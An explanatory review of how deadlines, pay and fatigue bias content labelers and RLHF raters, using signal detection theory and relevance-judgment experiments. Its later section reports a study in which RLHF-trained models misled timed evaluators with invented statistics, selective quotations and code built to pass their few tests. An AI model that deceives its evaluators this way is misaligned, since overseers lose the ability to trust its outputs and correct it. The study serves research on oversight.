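# Time pressure, pay and fatigue as causes of systematic error among content labelers

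## How working conditions can turn into systematic labeling error

Content labeling is the paid work of sorting text, images, video or AI output into categories, or rating them. A labeler may decide whether a post is hate speech, whether a video shows a real killing, or which of two chatbot answers is better. A labeler whose decision also removes or keeps a user's post is a moderator, and one who judges a model's answer is a rater. Many labelers work long sessions against a timer or a daily quota, for a low hourly wage or a piece rate (a fixed sum per item). Some look at disturbing material for much of the day. These conditions matter for the workers' health and income, and they may also matter for the labels, especially if they push errors in a direction that an employer or an AI developer could predict.

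### Who labels, and for whom

Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, repeat an earlier estimate that over 100,000 people moderate content for pay. Some work directly for a platform, some find the work through online labor markets, and others work for outsourcing firms, which employ labelers on behalf of a platform or an AI developer. Meta has used moderators from Accenture and similar companies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Much of the outsourced work has moved to poorer countries. Pidoux and Tighanimine (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, found it in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. They also found that 17 major firms serve mostly North American and European clients and hire on short-term contracts.

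AI developers draw on a similar mix. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes both digital platforms that hand out single tasks without long-term commitment and conventional firms with offices and employment contracts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that for an early project Anthropic hired mainly US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The company picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. Choosing people by volume may well favor fast workers, though nobody seems to have tested that here. For later models Anthropic has relied on several "data work platforms", whose workers pick preferred outputs, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria and try to provoke unsafe ones.

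These workers' reports about time and pay are fairly consistent. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, and more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor who worked for a leading AI lab through a broker described a sharp cut in the time per task and no pay for tasks that ran over. Both sources give workers' accounts of pressure, but neither compared anyone's labels with a correct answer.

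Some of these jobs are now disappearing. Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years and give AI systems more of the repetitive review of graphic content, while people train and evaluate those systems. About half of the company's human moderation requests had already gone to language models, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times. Those models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, so systematic errors in the old labels could persist after the reviewers have left. Meta says that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers, but measuring this requires reference answers that someone also has to label.

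### Where the labels go

In moderation, each label affects one post. Someone whose post is wrongly removed can appeal, but it is less obvious who would contest a harmful post that stays up.

Labels are also used to train safety classifiers, which are programs that learn from thousands of examples marked harmful or acceptable and then score new posts, prompts or model outputs. A classifier learns the labelers' mistakes along with their good judgments, to the extent that the mistakes follow a pattern.

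Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses labels to shape the behavior of a language model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual method assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) and fits the scores to the raters' choices. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. Raters never see most of these new answers, but the scores are based on their earlier judgments, so a consistent bias in those judgments can carry over into the scores.

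In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Someone has to judge which of the resulting outputs are unacceptable. The developer then adds the inputs that produced them to the training data with the correct label, retrains the model, and searches again. If a labeler passes a bad output as acceptable, the input that produced it is either left out of the training data or added with the wrong label, and the developer undercounts the model's remaining failures.

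### Discrimination and threshold

Random labeling errors fall in both directions and have no common cause, as when a labeler's finger slips. They tend to cancel out over many labels. Systematic errors lean one way across items or labelers, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not cancel them out. A labeler who lets borderline threats through late in the shift produces systematic error, and so does a team whose instructions overlook a whole type of abuse.

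Signal detection theory can measure a labeler's lean toward one label. In this theory, each item gives the labeler some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful items give more on average than harmless ones, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The labeler calls an item harmful when the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The decision threshold, written c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the labeler requires evidence above the midpoint before calling an item harmful.

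The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the labeler marks as harmful, and the remaining harmful items are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the labeler marks as harmful. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Researchers usually measure a labeler's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (FA), then use them to estimate the labeler's sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(FA), and criterion, c = −½(z(H) + z(FA)), where z is the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same estimators to the question of when language models act.

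The table gives three labelers. Its last three columns assume a queue of 1,000 items of which 50 are harmful.

| Labeler | d' | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful items missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8 | 151 | 84% |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 15 | 63 | 92% |
| Weaker discrimination | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 11 | 215 | 77% |

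Weaker discrimination increases both kinds of error. A higher threshold roughly doubles the misses but cuts false alarms by more than half, and overall accuracy improves because most items in the queue are acceptable. An employer who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the labeler with the higher threshold had improved.

Poor discrimination and a displaced threshold also need different repairs. More time, clearer images or better training may restore discrimination. A displaced threshold more likely comes from instructions, penalties or habit, and an analyst who knows its size can sometimes correct for it afterwards. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue*, a 2026 study of mental fatigue, computes measures of both discrimination and threshold because each can affect accuracy independently of the other.

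### What a majority vote can repair

A common safeguard is to collect several labels per item and keep the majority answer. If five labelers err independently and each misses a harmful item with probability m, the vote misses it when at least three of them do:

10m³(1 − m)² + 5m⁴(1 − m) + m⁵

A majority vote of five independent labelers reduces an individual miss rate of 20% to about 6%. It reduces a rate of 40% only to about 32%, and it raises a rate of 60% to about 68%. With 25 labelers, 40% falls to about 15% and 60% rises to about 85%. Voting increases misses once the individual miss rate passes 50%, which in signal detection terms happens when c exceeds d'/2. A large enough independent vote can therefore compensate for a raised threshold only if c stays below d'/2.

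Majority voting helps even less when some items are harder than others, as is true of real items. Suppose the average miss rate is 40% because labelers miss 10% of the easy half of the items and 70% of the hard half. A majority vote among five labelers reduces misses on the easy half to about 1% but raises them on the hard half to about 84%. The average becomes 42%, slightly worse than a single labeler's. It is also doubtful that labelers' errors are independent, since five people who work under the same deadline for the same firm may well take the same shortcut on the same items. And if a developer trains a model on the individual labels, or on the share of labelers who said "harmful", the bias remains however many labelers there are, because no majority vote is taken.

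Kappa, the usual quality statistic, does not detect errors that labelers share. It measures how often labelers give the same label, corrected for chance matches, rather than how often the label is right. Suppose that two hurried labelers both mark a post as harmful only when it contains a slur. They agree on every post and reach a perfect kappa, but both miss every politely worded threat. Careful labelers can also disagree about borderline posts, so low agreement does not always indicate error.

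### Why a deadline favors the default answer

People who decide faster make more mistakes, which is called the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Standage, Blohm and Dorris (2014), in *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off*, review the standard account. The decision-maker collects noisy evidence, and the running total moves up for one answer and down for the other. When the total reaches the upper or lower bound, the decision-maker gives that bound's answer. Distant bounds make decisions slower and more accurate. Someone in a hurry moves the bounds closer, and then a short run of misleading evidence is enough to produce a wrong answer.

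In the simplest version, suppose the total drifts toward the correct answer by 1 unit per second, with noise of standard deviation 1 over each second, and the bounds are +1 for "harmful" and −1 for "acceptable". A labeler who starts at zero is right 88% of the time. Halving the distance to the bounds lowers this to 73%, but errors are still equally likely on harmful and acceptable items.

The labeler may also start slightly toward "acceptable", at −0.25, perhaps because most posts in the queue are harmless. With the wide bounds, this labeler misses 21% of harmful items and raises false alarms on 6% of acceptable ones. Halving the bounds makes decisions about four times as fast, but it raises the miss rate to 54% and the false alarm rate only to 10%. The initial lean is unchanged, but it covers a larger share of the shorter distance to the bound. In signal detection terms, d' falls from 2.3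 to 1.2 and c rises from 0.35 to 0.69, so the deadline both reduces sensitivity and strengthens the bias toward "acceptable". Because the miss rate is now above 50%, a majority vote among such labelers would increase it further.

Experiments on simple laboratory tasks are consistent with this. In *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, knowing in advance which answer was more likely strongly biased people's fast responses but hardly affected their slow ones. The result held up in a second sample of 50 people on Mechanical Turk. Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, told participants which answer paid more and then made them respond at various times. The bias toward the better-paid answer was largest at short times and shrank as participants took in more evidence.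 They point out that an ideal decision-maker would show the same pattern. It makes sense to rely on what is likely or profitable when there is little evidence, so a hurried labeler who falls back on the default is not necessarily careless.

Time pressure may also lower accuracy in ways other than reducing how long people look. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* compares trials on which people took about equally long to respond under different deadlines. Accuracy was still lower under the tighter deadline, and a model with closer decision bounds, which require less evidence for a choice, reproduced the drop.

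It is less clear which answer serves as the default. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, a study of repeated economic choices, found that time pressure moved people toward the safe option, whether or not they usually chose it. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018), people divided money between themselves and someone else, and time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. If labelers differ in that way, a deadline would exaggerate each person's leaning, and the leanings might partly cancel across a mixed team. All of these tasks are far simpler than deciding whether a joke is a threat, so they suggest a mechanism worth looking for in labeling but don't show how large the effect would be there.

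### Possible directions of error

Each of the four working conditions could lower discrimination, which would increase both kinds of error. Each could also plausibly move the threshold in either direction. The entries below are hypotheses.

| Condition | Misses would rise if | False alarms would rise if |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | "acceptable" is the usual answer or takes fewer clicks | labelers treat "harmful" as the safe answer when in doubt |
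| Pay | a piece rate rewards speed, and "harmful" requires extra steps such as naming the rule | the employer punishes misses more heavily than false alarms |
| Fatigue | labelers slide toward the most frequent answer in a mostly harmless queue | they do the same in a queue of mostly violent material |
| Exposure | desensitization, a weaker reaction after repeated exposure, makes borderline items look mild | labelers become watchful, or mark items quickly to get them off the screen |

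The entry on fatigue has some laboratory support. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, people chose their most frequent option more and more as the session went on, but time pressure affected the same people differently. Tired and rushed labelers may therefore err in opposite directions.

Pay can cause systematic error even if labelers' speed doesn't change. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for overall accuracy, and 5% of the queue is harmful. A labeler with a d' of 2 who responds sensibly to the bonus would use the threshold that earns the most, which is c = ln(0.95/0.05)/d', or about 1.47. At that threshold, the labeler is right on 96% of all items but misses 68% of the harmful ones. Marking everything "acceptable" without looking would score 95%.

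Working conditions may also have no effect on labeling error. A sixty-second timer makes no difference for an item that takes ten seconds, and experienced labelers may need very little evidence to judge the cases they see daily. Higher pay might increase the number of items labelers finish without changing the quality of their labels.

### What would count as evidence

In the most convincing test, researchers assign the working condition at random and check the labels against answers they have good reason to trust. Without random assignment, a comparison of fast and slow labelers mostly compares different people and different items. Some labelers may be fast because they are skilled, and a firm may allow more time for its hardest queue. Researchers can get trusted answers by giving a panel of experts ample time, planting items whose status is known, or using questions of fact. Without trusted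 answers, a study can show that a condition changed the labels but not that it made them worse.

The layout of a labeling task can change the labels workers give. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 online workers to five versions of one task, in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets. Workers who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech. Those who labeled their whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language marked 33.5%. The layout also affected classifiers trained on the labels. For offensive language, the model trained on the one-screen labels did worse than the other four.

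Kern and colleagues could not tell which layout produced the better labels, because they had no trusted answer to compare them with and doubt that one exists for hate speech. The lower figure may reflect misses, or the higher one false alarms. Workers also marked fewer tweets as offensive when they reached that question after a full batch of hate-speech questions (54.4%) than when it came first (59.0%), and models predicted the later labels less well. Fatigue would explain this, as Kern and colleagues suggest, but they did not measure it, and the order of the questions could have changed the answers of workers who were not tired.

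Studies that find no loss of accuracy need the same scrutiny. Suppose two groups each judge 100 harmful items and each miss 20. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% margin around it is about 11 percentage points either way, and wider if a few labelers supplied most of the judgments. Such a study could easily fail to detect that a deadline raised the miss rate from 20% to 28%. With 2,000 harmful items in each group, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points, and a null result rules out most effects that an employer would care about.

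## Experiments that put a time limit on relevance judgments

Most experiments that varied how much time workers had come from research on search engines. To test a search engine, researchers need to know which documents match a topic, so they pay people to read documents and label each one relevant or not. The task resembles content labeling in that a worker compares a text with a written description and picks a category. Researchers can also check hurried work against reference labels, mostly from TREC, a yearly US evaluation of search systems that employs its own assessors. However, the documents are news articles, and workers judge what they are about rather than whether they are acceptable.

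### Crowd workers with 3 to 50 seconds

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports that limits on judging time improved the labels, and that quality was best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. This conflicts with the speed-accuracy tradeoff. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, contains the full study and describes four experiments with workers in the United States and India on CrowdFlower, an online labor platform.

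Kappa measures how well the workers' labels agree with reference labels. Six master's students had made the main reference labels for an earlier project, rating documents on four levels from not relevant to highly relevant. TREC's assessors had also judged many of these documents as simply relevant or not relevant. The two sets of reference labels agree with each other at a kappa of only 0.55 to 0.77, depending on how the four levels are converted to two, so a worker's kappa of 0.5 is less poor than it sounds.

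In the first experiment, workers judged eight documents on one of five topics with no time limit. The median judgment took 13 seconds, and about 80% took less than 35 seconds. Judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds matched the reference better than very quick or very slow ones. Judging time was unrelated to document length, which suggests that many workers did not read to the end.

In the second experiment, the document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. Workers could answer before or after it disappeared, but at 7 and 3 seconds they typically answered afterward, from memory. Kappa with the students' ratings was 0.43 at 30 seconds, 0.52 at 15, 0.51 at 7 and 0.39 at 3 among US workers, and 0.40, 0.43, 0.36 and 0.35 among workers in India. Agreement was lowest at 3 seconds in both countries, but US workers did not do visibly worse at 7 seconds than at the longer limits. However,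 everyone got the longest limit first and the shortest last, and workers without a limit also did worse on their first two documents, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from the short limits. Practice probably also explains why agreement was lower at 30 seconds than at 15, though that difference was not significant.

The last two experiments reused the topics from the untimed experiment. In one, workers had up to 15 or 30 seconds for each document. In the other, they could not answer until a fixed display time had passed.

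| Time per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Setting a maximum time made almost no difference by this measure. The thesis claims a gain in agreement with TREC's labels, but it measures that gain from untimed kappas of 0.28 and 0.24, whereas its table of majority labels gives 0.34 and 0.36. Measured from the table's figures, a 15-second maximum raises kappa by 0.04 for US workers and lowers it by 0.01 for workers in India.

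The large improvement, from 0.50 to 0.61, appeared only among US workers who had to look at each document for exactly 30 seconds. The median worker without a limit had spent 13 seconds, so this rule must have slowed most people down. Unlike a moderator's daily quota, it set a minimum time as well as a maximum. Part of the gain may also be noise, because the comparison is between separate runs rather than randomly assigned groups, and the US figure varies between neighboring display times (0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30).

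The fixed-display experiment also tested whether many quick labels can replace a few slow ones. Each document got about 150 seconds of viewing in total, split among 25 workers at 6 seconds each, five at 30 seconds or three at 50. In India, kappa was 0.38 with 25 quick labels and 0.50 with five slower ones. In the United States, it was 0.54 and 0.61. A vote of 25 should have corrected most independent errors, so the hurried workers may well have shared some mistakes. When Maddalena used three workers at every display time, quality rose up to about 30 seconds and then leveled off. Kappa does not separate misses from false alarms, so these experiments don't show which type of error the hurried workers tended to make.

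### Fifteen, thirty or sixty seconds in the laboratory

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) does separate the two kinds of error. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, 48 participants, nearly all of them students, each judged 120 newspaper articles, half of them relevant. Everyone worked under limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds, both with full articles and with a single paragraph that an algorithm had picked as the most relevant. Rahbariasl rotated the order across participants so that practice would not favor any one limit. When time ran out, the text disappeared, but the participant still had to answer.

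| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time used | 9.0 s | 12.3 s | 17.0 s |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Relevant articles labeled relevant | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Irrelevant articles labeled relevant | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The shortest limit nearly halved the time people used. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, which was not a significant loss (p = 0.18). With 1,920 judgments under each limit, the 95% margin around that difference is roughly three points either way, so the true loss could be four or five points. Discrimination between relevant and non-relevant documents also fell, though not quite significantly (p = 0.08).

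False alarms rose more clearly, from 23% at 60 seconds to 30% at 15 seconds (p < 0.001). The threshold also fell (p = 0.0006), which contradicts Rahbariasl's conclusion that it did not change. Rahbariasl also omits the minus sign from the usual formula for c, and therefore describes the participants as lenient toward "relevant" overall. With the usual sign, as in the table, they were slightly strict, and less so when they had to hurry.

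This shift hardly changed accuracy because half of the articles were relevant and hurried participants also caught a few more of those. In a queue of 1,000 items with only 50 relevant ones, the same rates would produce about 285 false alarms and 70% accuracy at 15 seconds, compared with 219 false alarms and 76% accuracy at 60 seconds. People may behave differently when relevant items are rare, but a null result from a balanced set need not carry over to a moderation queue.

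If judging an article "relevant" corresponds to judging a post "harmful", this error is the opposite of labeling too many posts "acceptable" when hurried. One possible reason is that people notice a matching word immediately but take longer to see that the article doesn't fit the description. A moderator who reacted the same way would remove too many posts that merely contain an alarming word.

Participants felt more time pressure under shorter limits. They rated it on a five-point scale, with 1 as the most negative answer. The average rating for full articles was 2.0 at 15 seconds, 2.3 at 30 and 2.9 at 60. For single paragraphs it was 2.4, 3.0 and 3.1. A later paper by Rahbariasl and Smucker, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), used the same limits with 60 participants. Again, a 15-second limit sped up the work without significantly affecting quality. Participants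 liked short summaries with a 60-second limit best.

Shortening the text may be a less harmful way to save time than shortening the limit. In Rahbariasl's thesis, people took 10.6 seconds to judge a paragraph and 14.9 to judge a full article, and they were at least as accurate with the paragraph (72% against 70%). However, Rahbariasl had trained the algorithm that chose the paragraphs on the same official judgments later used to measure accuracy, so it may have chosen better paragraphs than it would for new material.

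### Why a limit may do little harm

Many people finish before the limit. In Rahbariasl's data, participants exceeded the 15-second limit on 21% of full articles and 15% of single paragraphs. The limit still seems to have made them faster on the rest, since their average time was much lower than under the 60-second limit.

Some real labeling is done at speeds within the range of these time limits. Crowd workers in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) took about 14 seconds to decide whether a tweet was misogynistic hate speech, with a standard deviation of 5. A 30-second limit would rarely have interrupted them, but a 15-second limit often would have. According to the University of Queensland (2025), moderators interviewed in India routinely received about 1,500 items for an eight-hour shift, which leaves 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks. That is also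 well within the range tested, but the experiments covered 8 or 120 documents, and the participants had no long rulebook to apply. A quota also lets moderators save time on easy items and use it on hard ones, which a timer on each item prevents.

Workers also don't always spend extra time reading. Maddalena suspects that judgments taking more than 30 seconds in the untimed experiment came from people who were doing something else at the same time. A time limit would keep these workers focused on the document. But some judgments could have been slow because the documents were difficult, and a limit would not improve those judgments.

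Completion time is a poor guide to quality. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) gave workers 30 documents and no time limit. Everyone who finished in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds a document, had an accuracy below 80%. Among most of those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%. A minimum time could screen out people who click at random, but these results give little reason to expect slow workers to be careful.

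Finally, people can often judge topic relevance from the gist of an article. A headline and a few sentences are usually enough to tell that an article is about railway accidents. Consistent with this, participants were no less accurate on average when they saw a single paragraph instead of the full article.

### When the result should not hold

A time limit should cause errors when labelers can't finish reading within it. Someone who reads 240 words a minute reads 60 words in 15 seconds. That is enough for a short post, but in a long document the labeler would not reach a threat in the eighth paragraph and would probably mark the document as acceptable.

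Details should cause errors even in short items. Rahbariasl's topics allow a rough check because some depended on a specific condition. An article on human smuggling counted as relevant only if the incident involved ten or more people, and accuracy on that topic fell from 73% with full articles to 66% with single paragraphs. On the use of dogs in law enforcement, where almost any mention counted, accuracy rose from 63% to 80%. Neither change is visible in the average for all topics. Eye damage from ultraviolet light did not fit the pattern, because accuracy rose from 63% to 73% even though participants had to trace the cause of the damage.

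The results for the time limits themselves support this idea less. Accuracy on human smuggling was 65% with a 15-second limit and 70% with a 60-second limit, but on the much simpler topic of dogs it was 67% and 75%. Each figure is based on about 320 judgments, too few to show which kind of topic loses more accuracy. Maddalena's workers did worst on two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet eye damage, and the thesis suggests that time limits suit general topics better.

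Deciding whether two photographs show the same person depends much more on detail. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, participants were worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs when they had 2 or 4 seconds per pair than when they had 10. At 2 seconds, accuracy on pairs of different people fell to 58%, while accuracy on pairs of the same person stayed about the same. This suggests that people who had not yet spotted a difference answered "same", although the test for a one-sided effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). *Matching Faces Against the Clock* found lower accuracy with a target of 1 second than with 2 or 4 seconds, and 6 of its 20 participants could not keep to the 1-second target over the whole experiment. A labeler looking for a small violation in an image faces a similar problem, and would naturally answer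 "acceptable" if time ran out before they found one.

### Time limits on harm labels

A short search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigns time limits to people labeling toxicity, hate speech or policy violations. One may exist, but for now the effect of a deadline on such labels has to be inferred from other tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) covers a similar subject. In that study, 1,854 US adults saw 15 pairs of social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a policy modeled on that of X, formerly Twitter. The researchers recorded how long each choice took but set no time limit, so their data cannot show the effect of a deadline.

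*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports the closest controlled test, in which people tried to tell true news headlines from false ones. Accuracy was 72.7% without time pressure and 69.6% with it. Discrimination fell from 1.44 to 1.17 (95% interval for the drop, 0.18 to 0.34), and people became no more inclined to call a headline true.

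Headlines are short, so the loss is unlikely to come from text that people had no time to read. The drop in discrimination is also not much larger than the 0.17 drop between Rahbariasl's 60-second and 15-second limits, which was not statistically significant. That drop may have been real but too small for a study of 48 participants to confirm. The threshold fell for relevance judgments but did not change for headlines, so an employer who wanted to correct for a deadline's effect on hate-speech labels would have to measure the direction of that effect on those labels.

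## Judging language-model answers against a timer

Chatbot answers are harder to judge quickly than news articles, partly because training on earlier ratings can favor answers that merely look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with timed evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Raters for Google and other AI developers also work against timers, but the evidence about them consists of their own accounts, a few internal documents and company statements.

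### An experiment with limits of three and ten minutes

For a reading task, Wen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. For each question, they kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. A language model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. An evaluator who could see the passage and the argument then had three minutes to decide which option was right.

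The programming task used problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic coding exercises. The model wrote a Python program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Evaluators could write their own test cases and run the program on them.

Both tasks have answers that researchers can trust. For each reading question, a panel of three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct option. Each programming problem came with about 34 tests, and a program that failed any of them counted as wrong.

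The evaluators were better qualified than many commercial raters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and had each judge ten practice arguments. They dropped the least accurate, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10 after removing those who cheated or wrote careless tests.

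Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per judgment, an evaluator who was always right would earn $60 an hour, and one who was always wrong would earn $30. A programming judgment paid between $1 and $9, depending on whether it was right and on the evaluator's stated confidence. Neither scheme paid more for approving an answer than for rejecting it, so the bonuses gave evaluators no reason to favor either verdict.

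The programming bonuses rewarded overconfidence. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 for claiming full certainty, $3 for claiming 75% confidence and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

### Errors before and after RLHF

Evaluators judged answers from two versions of each model, one before and one after RLHF (training on a reward that stands in for human approval). Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators did not know which version had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

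Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments in an earlier study of debate, and another on users' choices between two models' answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website. For programming, the model received a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

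In the table, a miss is a wrong answer that an evaluator approved (a "false positive" in the paper). The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| | Reading, debate reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Miss rate, wrong answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
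| Rise in approval, all answers | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models became hardly any more correct. When evaluators judged the model trained with the debate reward, they were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Error rose for 71% of evaluators with the debate reward, 76% with the Arena reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not account for the increase. The size of each rise is less certain. Each miss rate is based on about 100 wrong answers, which gives each rise a margin of error of about 13 percentage points if every answer received one judgment. The programming result also depends on only ten people, and the test across evaluators was barely significant (p = 0.049).

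The published figures allow a rough estimate of which way the additional errors lean. Let ΔA be the rise in approval and ΔE the rise in error, and suppose that the share of correct answers stays the same. Then, as shares of all answers:

additional wrong answers approved = (ΔA + ΔE)/2

additional correct answers approved = (ΔA − ΔE)/2

After RLHF, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 answers in programming, and no more correct ones. With the Arena reward, they approved about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more correct answer. With the debate reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. RLHF therefore made evaluators worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in all three cases, and in two of them nearly all the additional errors were approvals of wrong answers.

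Majority voting would not fix the higher miss rates after RLHF. Before RLHF, a vote of five independent evaluators would reduce the miss rate from 41% to 33% with the debate reward and from 30% to 16% in programming. After RLHF, it would raise the miss rate from 65% to 77% with the debate reward and from 70% to 84% with the Arena reward, and reduce it only from 48% to 46% in programming.

### How wrong answers passed inspection

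Evaluators relied on quick checks, and RLHF produced answers that passed them. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, it argued consistently for its answer, and evaluators found its invented statistics and selective quotations more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because its "statement and statistics" seemed to support it.

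Evaluators checking a program often looked first for code that would fail on unusual inputs. RLHF made this sign of a wrong program rarer. It also gave wrong programs a more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests. In one example, the pre-RLHF model's program passed 58.3% of the full test set but failed the evaluator's first test, while the post-RLHF model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

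Someone short of time would choose checks like these, and the programming reward gave the model credit for passing two of them. A developer who trains a model on hurried ratings could unintentionally get the same result.

### The role of the time limit

The time limit cannot explain the rise in errors, because Wen and colleagues used the same limit before and after RLHF. Evaluators did not try less hard after RLHF either. On the reading task, they used all three minutes both before and after. On the programming task, they spent 540 seconds per program before RLHF and 558 after, when they also wrote slightly more tests.

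The effect also doesn't require time pressure among the people whose judgments train the reward model. The debate reward came from people who judged without a time limit, and misses still rose by 24.1 points, about as much as with the Arena reward (23.5 points). When models were trained on actual correctness, they became more correct and misses rose much less. The other rewards were flawed because people could be persuaded, with or without a deadline.

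The deadline might still contribute to the high error rate. At 240 words a minute, a 3,750-word passage takes about 16 minutes to read. Evaluators could read only about a fifth of it in three minutes, so they had to search for the relevant part and trust the argument on the rest. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF, and since they used the full three minutes, many could probably have used more. Comparing them with the untimed panel would be unfair, though, because the panel's answers define what counts as correct.

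More time might also reduce the effect of RLHF. Someone who has read the whole passage can recognize an invented quotation but may still accept a subtle fallacy. To test whether more time helps, researchers could randomly assign limits of 3, 10 and 30 minutes to evaluators of the same answers. If the gap between the two versions of the model shrank as the limit grew, the time limit would be part of the cause.

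Another possible remedy is to give evaluators help. One form is debate, in which two sides argue for opposite answers, but the results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022), whom Wen and colleagues followed in using a time limit, reported that two-turn debate did not help people with hard reading questions. Khan and colleagues (2024), who set no time limit, reported that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the better result to the lack of a time limit. Other researchers have tried splitting a task into parts, generating test cases and having a model write critiques, but Wen and colleagues note that few of these trials used subtle, misleading errors.

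Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception automatically from a model's internal activity. The method worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

Both models were small (about 7 billion parameters), and evaluators judged whether answers were correct, not whether they were harmful. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current chatbots or hate-speech ratings. The result is most relevant where harm depends on facts, as in an answer about drug doses.

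### Timers for Google's raters

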